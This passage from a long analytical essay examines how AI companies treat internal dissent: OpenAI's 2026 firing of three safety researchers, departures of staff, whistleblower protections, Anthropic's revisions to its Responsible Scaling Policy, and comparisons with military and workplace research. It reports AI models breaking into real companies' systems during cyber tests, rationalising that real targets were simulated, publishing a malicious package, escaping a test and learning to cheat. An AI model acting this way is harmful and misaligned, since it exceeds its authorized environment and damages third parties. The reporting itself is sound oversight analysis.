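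The Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". A week later, the researchers published a letter to the company's safety committees. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collected each researcher's separate account of why they were dismissed.

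| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason for dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Keeping models' chain of thought readable; technical contact for METR, one of the outside reviewers of the break-in | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-leading the work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe | She had opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes |
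| Mikita Balesni | Alignment tests; an effort to get several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | Board members and senior executives knew about the work; he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details |

Nobody disputes that the researchers talked to outside safety experts or that OpenAI investigated them before dismissing them. Wang accepts that she opened the email. The two sides disagree about whether anyone shared confidential information, whether the rules were clear, and why OpenAI dismissed them. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Korbak and colleagues reply that the company had treated the same conduct as normal a month before it became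 grounds for dismissal.

OpenAI has disclosed very little else. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not name any or link the dismissals to METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that METR was exactly the reason. Without written reasons, it is much harder to tell whether the company gave one explanation in private and another in public. Rumours about a leaked board-level memo also circulated in the company, but the researchers say nobody ever accused them of the leak.

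The three deny that they were The Information's source. They say the article damaged their attempt to negotiate limits on hard-to-read models with other companies. That is plausible, since a rival would hesitate to share its plans with people who leak. But someone worried that models' reasoning was becoming unreadable might also have wanted the public to know. The chats could help settle the matter, though any messages that were automatically deleted are no longer available as evidence. The use of disappearing messages at OpenAI goes back at least to 2023, when Sutskever sent a disappearing email.

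### What could settle it

The company has a reasonable defense. A developer's model designs are worth stealing, and weeks earlier police had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where its executives met. Any security team would have become stricter after that. Employers also often avoid publishing details about people they have dismissed, for legal reasons, so OpenAI's silence is not evidence of a bad motive. OpenAI had also just held back a model on its own researchers' advice, which a company determined to punish safety concerns would be unlikely to do.

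All three people were campaigning for openness, which still looks suspicious. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a reprint of a later Journal report, describes them as fighting to keep AI systems' workings visible and to let outsiders examine them. But a rule against careless contact with outsiders would catch mostly safety researchers even if OpenAI enforced it fairly, because they talk to outside safety groups far more than engineers who run data centres do.

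The dismissed employees are best compared with others who did the same thing. Suppose OpenAI's records showed that 20 employees had discussed unreleased models with outsiders over Signal, and that 8 of them had campaigned for openness. If the company had picked three of the 20 at random to dismiss, the chance that all three would come from those 8 would be (8 × 7 × 6)/(20 × 19 × 18), or about 5%. Dismissing three campaigners would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the campaigning mattered, unless those three had also shared more than the others. If OpenAI had dismissed everyone who held such discussions, or nobody else had held them, there would be little reason to suspect that the campaigning mattered.

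Dates would also help show whether the investigation began with the leak and worked through everyone who knew about the design, or began with three particular people, which would be more worrying. The text of the rule, the date the company wrote it, and the messages of whoever made the final decision would help too. OpenAI has all of this in its files.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI for some of this information in a letter on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that the letter contained 11 groups of questions, with answers due by 13 November. It asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. It also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested that Altman promise not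 to fire people who share safety information. OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from the lawmakers about its security was incomplete because it did not mention the two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring before the break-in.

At least one more disputed dismissal took place between the cases of 2024 and October 2026. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led product policy, opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce more explicit material. According to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, citing sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised.

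Several such cases in under three years are more troubling than one, but the press hears mainly about people who contest their dismissal and have something newsworthy to say. OpenAI has presumably fired many others for leaks or misconduct without press coverage. Altman was chief executive throughout, so we cannot tell from these cases whether a different leader would have handled critics differently. The public evidence does not establish whether OpenAI retaliated against Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

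### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after the Journal reported the dismissals, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had left OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). No public report links his departure to the dismissals, and he does not claim that anyone punished him.

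He objects to the doctrine OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He argues that the failures get bigger as models become more capable. He wants developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection. He never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

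The argument is sound, though limited. If each launch has a 5% chance of a serious problem that nobody foresaw, the chance of at least one in 12 launches is about 46%. To reduce that to 10%, the company would have to cut the risk of each launch to about 0.9%, which it can't do by fixing only the problems that have already happened.

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that some problems are almost impossible to find any other way. Users noticed the flattering version of ChatGPT within days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it. Safe industries also learned from failures. The Navy, for example, created SUBSAFE only after it lost the Thresher. The disagreement is therefore about how bad the next failure could be, since a company can withdraw a flattering chatbot but can't undo a break-in at someone else's servers. Robinson cites the Hugging Face incident, which supports his worry about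 scale but works less well as a criticism of iterative deployment, because the agents escaped from an internal test, not a release. A company that never released anything until it was sure would still have had to run tests like that one.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". He said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and promised better monitoring, stronger security in testing and more work with outside evaluators. The company paused in August and September only after the break-in, which is roughly the pattern Robinson describes.

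Robinson gave a reason for leaving that is more relevant to how dissent disappears. He wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider them. He had hired a public relations firm by the time he published, so he had prepared his case with some care, but he probably didn't invent an explanation that reflects poorly on him. If he is right, production pressure can keep people from objecting even when they aren't afraid, because those who see a problem are too busy with work such as launch reports.

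### Intent and effect

The three dismissals could have silenced other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for all of them, because employees respond to the rule as they understand it. Someone who doesn't know exactly what the company forbids has to be more cautious than someone who does, and will probably avoid some conversations that OpenAI would have been happy for them to have.

A researcher might hold $2 million in shares that she would lose if OpenAI fired her. If she thinks a call to an outside expert carries a 1% risk of dismissal, her expected loss from making it is $20,000. If three colleagues lose their jobs and her estimate rises to 5%, the expected loss rises to $100,000. Most of the benefit of the call would go to other people, so she might reasonably decide not to make it, whatever OpenAI's motives.

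The rule was probably unclear in at least one respect. The researchers say OpenAI was working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Greenblatt worked at Redwood, one of OpenAI's outside reviewers, so talking to him was not obviously forbidden, although that would depend on what they discussed.

It is harder to show that anyone has stopped speaking up. The three researchers say their former colleagues are afraid to speak, and Wang warned those colleagues that they "could be next, without being told why". The researchers have the strongest reason to believe this, and they had just lost daily contact with the staff they were describing.

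The older evidence is mixed. In Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo, who had also already left, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. In 2025, employees of several leading developers told a group that supports whistleblowers that they did not know or trust their companies' reporting systems, and one expected subtle consequences for using them rather than dismissal. On the other hand, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 petition asking the US government to help pace AI development, so many employees are willing to put a concern in writing, at least when many colleagues are doing the same and no company secrets are involved.

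None of this measures a change after 1 October. OpenAI could measure one by repeating an anonymous staff survey, or by comparing how many concerns employees raised and how many papers they wrote with outside groups before and after that date. A fall in complaints could mean that the company had fixed the problems or that staff had stopped mentioning them. If the number of incidents held steady while complaints fell, the second explanation would be more likely.

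As a simpler remedy, Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out in writing how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They also ask it to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI could do both without conceding anything about the dismissals.

### Who is protected, and for telling whom

Whistleblower protection usually depends on what a person disclosed and to whom, so someone who gives a true and important warning to the wrong recipient may have no protection.

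| Protection | People and subjects it covers | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents; a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and certain colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
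| EU whistleblower rules, which extend to the AI Act from August 2026 | People who learn through their work of a breach of the EU laws covered | The employer or public authorities; the public only in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports led to no action |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill from 2025 | Employees and contractors; breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let others steal AI technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people inside the company with authority to act |
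| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Staff; suspected breaches of the law or of company policy, including its safety framework | Company channels, including an anonymous hotline, and government agencies |

None of these clearly protects a private conversation with an outside expert, so Korbak and Balesni could not rely on them when they talked to METR or Greenblatt. Balesni says he also discussed his work on readable models with the company's board members and executives. SB 53 might protect him if he told a superior that hard-to-read models posed a catastrophic danger and had reasonable cause to believe it. The bar is high, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

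SB 53 also covers cases in which an employer cites a separate breach as the reason for a dismissal. The employee must first show that the protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. This puts most of the burden on the company, which holds the records. Aschenbrenner's dismissal raises a similar question, but the law came too late for him. The federal bill would suit his case better because it explicitly covers security lapses, and his memo to the board was about espionage. However, it would not cover the document he sent to three outside researchers.

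Beiermeister's objections to explicit material and her concerns about child safety would probably fall outside SB 53 because they did not concern a catastrophe on the scale that law covers. Other Californian law protects employees who report suspected illegal acts, but an unwise product can still be legal. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the main problem in her case is proof, since almost nobody outside the company could show that the dismissal was retaliation. They want Congress to widen the current proposals, which had not become law when they wrote in August 2026. The EU rules go further because they can protect someone who goes public about an imminent danger, but they mostly help people employed in Europe and apply only to breaches of the laws they cover.

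The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring have a stronger claim to protection than anyone the company dismissed, because they raised a safety problem inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for such reports, update the person reporting every month, and tell officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. If the two had used that channel in early 2026, and their warning met the law's definition of danger, the board should have heard about it within about three months. By emailing executives directly, they may have reached people who could act sooner but lost the guarantee that anyone else would find out.

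There is little public record of anyone using these protections. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators, but the commission has announced no action against the company. By mid-2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI companies to have published its whistleblowing policy. None of the six published figures on the reports they received or what happened to the people who made them. California's attorney general must begin publishing anonymized annual summaries of employees' reports in 2027.

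## Changed commitments and open disagreement at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders blamed OpenAI's problems partly on the people in charge. The seven left OpenAI and started a rival in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who said the founders thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some said Dario Amodei and Altman also had personal conflicts.

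Anthropic has different leaders from OpenAI but builds similar models in the same race. Its models also broke into other organizations' systems during tests, and it has withdrawn its best-known safety promise. This suggests that different leaders are not enough to prevent such problems, though the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's founders changed the governance as well as the leaders.

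### The case for building at the frontier

Anthropic's founding belief is that several groups will be able to build powerful AI, so careful developers should be among the leaders. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, makes this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the size of the danger depends on how developers build AI, and that Anthropic can reduce the danger from its rivals' models as well as its own.

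Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some talented people choose to work there because of it, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing recruits. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and finds that those companies almost always become more interested in it. There is some evidence for the mechanism. Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of its kind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and its main rivals later published their own.

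Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, even though it also gains influence over its rivals. Suppose Anthropic's example cuts the risk of disaster by 20%, but the extra competition leaves less time for safety research and so multiplies the risk by some factor. The strategy then reduces the risk overall only if that factor is below 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. Nobody can measure either effect, so Anthropic has to treat its belief that the strategy reduces risk as doctrine.

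Like the concept that misled Israeli intelligence in 1973, this doctrine can survive contrary signs. If rivals copy Anthropic, that can be read as a sign that the race to the top is working, and if they don't, as a sign that the world needs a careful developer at the frontier even more. Evidence against the doctrine would have to be more specific, such as rivals matching Anthropic's speed but not its safeguards, Anthropic giving up safeguards whenever they threatened its position, or Anthropic's accidents being no rarer or milder than other companies'.

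Amodei believes that safe AI is possible and names one condition for giving up, writing that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But the doctrine could also be wrong if safe AI is possible and Anthropic's presence makes it less likely. Amodei concedes many mistakes but thinks the company's record supports the strategy. Anthropic has changed its practices after several setbacks, but there is no known case of it publicly treating one as a reason to leave the frontier.

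### Revisions to the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest known version, shows how the policy has changed since 2023.

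| Version | Weakened or dropped | Strengthened or added | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Up to six months between full tests instead of three; no fixed list of tests | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on abilities and safeguards | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for helping states develop weapons | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
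| 2.2, May 2025 | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Nothing | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to keep risk acceptable whatever rivals do | Public safety goals; a risk report every three to six months | If careful developers pause alone, careless ones set the pace |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Full risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all with ordinary clearance; a narrower threshold for automated research | Disclosure of every redaction in public reports | Some information is very sensitive; the threshold was hard to define |

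A revision looks like learning if it follows a discovery about models or tests, and like yielding to pressure if it removes a duty just before that duty becomes burdensome. The 2024 changes look mostly like learning. Anthropic disclosed at the time that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Doubling the interval between tests after missing a deadline deserves some suspicion, but the delay was short and Anthropic reported it voluntarily.

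The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic's reason was plausible, because someone seeking help with a weapon is more likely to trick a public model than to steal one. But Anthropic made the exemption eight days before it first applied that security standard to a new model, so it may not have been able to meet the broader version in time.

The February 2026 rewrite is the clearest case of competition weakening a promise, because Anthropic gave competition as the reason. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. One company's pause does little good if less careful companies carry on, but Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. It also dropped the promise at about the time the promise might have started to matter. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was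 finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, which would have brought new duties.

GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. It also worried that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, Anthropic's example would lower standards across the industry, whereas Amodei relies on that example to raise them.

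Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will match their safeguards before proceeding. But if several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless, which may well describe the present race, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

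Both promises also depend on the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Since July 2026, the second test has excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it, leaving the overall pace steady. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration. But crossing it also makes outside review compulsory for heavily redacted risk reports, so a narrower definition may postpone that review. In November, Anthropic activated part of the policy just before its shares began trading, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report. If it activated the part on automated research, these duties may already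 apply.

### Three break-ins during tests

Anthropic discovered its own break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed one on 21 July 2026. Anthropic then began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the findings.

In each case a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

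- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognized that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
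- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic responded quickly once it started its review on 23 July. It halted all its cyber tests that day, identified the three incidents on the 24th, notified Irregular and tried to contact the three victims on the 27th, and told the public on the 30th. But the earliest break-in dated from April, so nobody had noticed it for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the break-ins either.

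Anthropic missed these break-ins because it was not looking closely enough. It usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts. A random 5% sample, for example, would have had only about a 26% chance of including any of the six bad runs (1 − 0.95⁶). There is no public evidence that anyone at Anthropic saw the break-ins and set them aside, as responders at OpenAI did with an early alert.

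People did dismiss valid warnings elsewhere in the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors had flagged faulty training tasks, which can teach a model to cheat, but human reviewers had sometimes rejected the flags as false alarms. By the spring, staff were producing new tasks faster than the company could check them, a familiar form of production pressure. In April, Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. It made this disruptive correction months before any public embarrassment.

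Anthropic also became more self-critical in explaining the break-ins. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and listed ways they differed from OpenAI's break-in. A month later it accepted that they had also exposed two alignment problems. The models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. By then Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and planned a review by METR, which had also examined OpenAI's break-in.

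Anthropic was less open with Congress. In a September letter, Rep. Casar complained that the company had withheld the logs he had asked for and had not fully answered most of his questions, including how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorized environment (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic may have had to protect the victims' details in the logs, but that would not have prevented it from giving a number.

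### Who can overrule the chief executive

Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may not directly own Anthropic shares. Fortune reported in October 2026, citing Anthropic's filing to go public, that the trust elects a majority of the board. A single share, which the seven founders hold through a company they own, carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else. The table combines these arrangements with the rules in the current policy.

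| Body | Power over safety decisions | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Make the final judgement on risk reports and the plans that depend on them | Need the approval of the board and the trust if the case for going ahead rests heavily on rivals' risks |
| Board | Approves changes to the policy | Consults the trust but does not need its consent |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors; can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Does not take everyday decisions |
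| Founders | Control most shareholder votes | Lose that control if fewer than three remain in their company for 90 days |

On paper this is a stronger check than OpenAI's, because people outside the company's management choose most of the directors. Nobody has publicly tested it, and OpenAI's board learned in 2023 that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough. A former Anthropic employee told The Verge that the trust had no "meaningful power" (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*).

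The founders' votes protect Anthropic from shareholders who might want faster releases, but not from a mistake that the founders share. All seven started the company believing it should be at the frontier, so they are unlikely to be the first to notice if that belief is wrong.

Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. The board receives a quarterly update on the reports, whether or not an investigation confirmed them, and complaints about the officer can go directly to a director. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate, and not to use contracts to stop former staff from raising safety concerns.

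This is a better escalation path than emailing executives, as the two worried employees at OpenAI did. But it covers only breaches of the policy, which now contains fewer firm promises. When Anthropic turned its promise to stop into a recommendation for the whole industry, an employee who thought the company should stop lost the clearest rule to cite. The July change also requires Anthropic to show its full risk reports to only 200 of its more than 5,000 employees, although others still see versions with few redactions.

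### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because, he said, neither company was acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026). He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that his main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human guidance. He expected such systems to be superhuman soon and able to "hack anything".

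Coxon told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he resigned two months before any of his shares would have vested. That is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that his forecast is accurate. His public case is more about the direction of the whole industry than about any particular decision that Anthropic hid or got wrong. The public record doesn't show what, if anything, he raised inside the company first. He has since spoken at a protest outside its headquarters but is not known to have testified under oath.

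Anthropic did not dismiss his fears. The Center for AI Safety's September newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models low-risk. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) adds that the company's alignment lead admitted it had no clear way to align superintelligent systems. A spokesperson later told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

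Few companies would let a senior employee give such an estimate of their own industry's danger. But the estimate does not challenge Anthropic's doctrine, under which greater danger strengthens the case for having careful people build the technology. Coxon started from much the same fear and concluded that Anthropic was making things worse. Just as an army can lose its most honest officers, a company that tolerates any amount of pessimism can still lose the people who reject its strategy.

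### Has disagreement changed any decision?

Amodei's public position has moved closer to that of his critics. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. By 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement, he had written an essay calling for a slowdown. The essay was probably coming regardless of that announcement, because on 31 August Anthropic had already promised to explain within weeks how it would help to pace development.

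The July petition on pacing AI development is earlier but weak evidence that Amodei gives way to staff who disagree with him. Some people in the industry credited it for the training pauses at both companies, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), but Amodei signed it himself, and the break-ins were reason enough to pause.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. Nothing in its policy is known to have required the delay, so dropping the old promise has not stopped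 Anthropic from slowing down voluntarily.

The decision closest to Coxon's complaint is Anthropic's new 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to make later models more capable. This is about a fifth of the perhaps 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every developer. The shorter wait is consistent with his view that one company can do only so much by itself, but it also keeps Anthropic close to its competitors' speed, which is what its critics object to.

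Anthropic is not known to have changed a plan to train or release a model after an employee objected. Such cases may have gone unreported, since companies rarely publish their internal arguments. Anthropic could settle the question, without naming anyone, by disclosing how many objections its staff have raised to planned training runs and releases, and how many of those plans it then changed.

The delay did not test the company's willingness to lose money either, because its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). A harder decision may come in January, when Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with the model's safety. If its safety staff ask for more time while a rival is releasing a better model, the company's response will be much stronger evidence of how much weight it gives to disagreement.

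## Factors that recur across the cases

Anthropic and OpenAI have different leaders, but both ran tests that nobody monitored closely enough. Comparing all the cases can show whether the same conditions recur under different leaders, as a structural explanation would predict, but it cannot prove that those conditions caused the failures.

### The cases side by side

The table covers eight conditions:

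- career dependence: the person giving the warning needed the goodwill of the person receiving it
- production pressure
- burden of proof on the objector
- unclear decision rights: people did not know, or disagreed about, who had to decide
- one route up: a warning could reach the top only through a single superior or office
- secrecy: rules or deliberate concealment kept relevant information from other teams
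- shared assumption: most of the people involved held the same mistaken belief
- unchecked leader: in practice, nobody could overrule the person in charge

"Yes" means the condition was present, and "no" means it was absent. A question mark means the public evidence does not settle whether it was present.

| Case | Career dependence | Production pressure | Burden on objector | Unclear rights | One route up | Secrecy | Shared assumption | Unchecked leader |
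|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnhem, 1944 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Israel, 1973 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | No |
| Israel, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Yes | No |
| Enemy count in Vietnam, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | No | No | No | No |
| Reports from Afghanistan | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | No | ? | ? | No |
| Navy collisions, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | ? | No |
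| SUBSAFE (a success) | No | Yes | No | No | No | ? | ? | No |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Yes | ? | Yes | No | No | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Grok's images, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? | Yes |
| ChatGPT update, 2025 | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | Yes | ? |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2025 | ? | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? | No | ? |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Yes | ? |
| OpenAI dismissals, 2024–26 | Yes | ? | ? | ? | No | ? | ? | ? |
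| Anthropic's test break-ins, 2026 | ? | Yes | ? | ? | No | ? | Yes | ? |

Some entries are debatable. For example, Israel counts as having one route in 1973 because Aman had a near monopoly on assessing the risk of war, although Mossad could also reach the prime minister. Hindsight may also have influenced the entries.

Career dependence is the most common condition, present in at least ten of the 13 failures. But almost everyone in a hierarchy depends on a superior, including people in organizations that never have a disaster, so career dependence is a poor predictor by itself. The burden of proof is more interesting because it fell on the objector in at least nine failures, while SUBSAFE, a success, is the only case in the table where it clearly fell on the people who wanted to go ahead. One success is a weak basis for comparison, but the pattern fits what happened before the Challenger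 launch.

At least nine of the 13 failures happened even though a second, independent route for warnings existed. This is surprising, because the rank-by-rank calculation for Vietnam suggested that one direct route would make a warning much more likely to arrive. Eisenhower's chief of staff, the CIA and the GAO all got their warnings to people with power, who disbelieved them or accepted the risk. The table leaves out any disasters that second routes prevented, so it doesn't show that they are useless.

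Two of the AI cases involve an unchecked leader, but none of the six military failures does. Even Montgomery had a superior who could have overruled him.

The table has question marks in 30 of the 56 cells for AI companies, but in only 8 of the 48 for the military failures. State commissions, auditors and historians have spent years investigating most of the military cases, with access to documents and witnesses, while no comparable body has examined an AI company.

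### Why people speak up or stay silent

Studies of ordinary workplaces avoid the problem of choosing cases by their outcome, because researchers survey people before anyone knows whether a disaster will follow. Much of this work builds on that of the psychologist Amy Edmondson, who compared hospital units in the 1990s. The better-led units seemed to make more medication mistakes, though she had expected them to make fewer. She concluded that their nurses were more willing to report mistakes, so a low count could mean either that staff were careful or that they were afraid to report.

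In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Edmondson defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss errors and ask for help.

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. It calculated how strongly psychological safety correlates with other conditions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and corrected the figures for imprecise questionnaires. The table gives some of the results for individuals.

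| Condition | Samples | People | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that depends on colleagues | 5 | 1,651 | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.00 |
| A clear role | 6 | 1,017 | 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.78 |
| Support from peers | 6 | 1,293 | 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.86 |
| Autonomy | 8 | 1,661 | 0.47 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Good relations with the leader | 30 | 10,180 | 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Employee's proactive personality | 6 | 4,830 | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.51 |
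| Employee's emotional stability | 8 | 2,936 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Employee's openness to experience | 5 | 2,249 | 0.03 | −0.11 to 0.18 |

People who know what their job requires tend to feel safer. This gives some support to the idea that unclear authority discourages warnings, although people can know their own duties without knowing who may stop a test. The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the figures for a particular company could be quite different.

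Feeling safe is only part of what makes people speak up. Across 8 samples and 4,758 people, the correlation between psychological safety and speaking up was 0.31, so safety accounts for about 10% of the variation in speaking up (0.31 squared). Psychological safety was more strongly correlated with sharing information, at 0.52.

Employees can also speak up about some things while staying silent about others. *When is silence golden*, a meta-analysis of employee silence, found that autonomy explained much of the variation in speaking up, while psychological safety explained much of the variation in staying silent. A company that gives its researchers a lot of freedom may therefore hear plenty of their ideas but not what they are afraid to say. Employees who suggest improvements tend to have higher job performance, while those who warn of harm tend to have lower performance. This may be partly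 because supervisors, who often rate performance, dislike warnings.

The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organizations as pathological, bureaucratic, or generative by how they treat information. In a pathological organization, people use information for personal power and punish whoever brings bad news. In a bureaucratic one, they neglect the messenger and protect their own department. A generative organization trains people to bring bad news and investigates what they report. Aman before 1973 looks mostly bureaucratic, though Zeira's treatment of officers who raised the alarm partly fits the pathological type.

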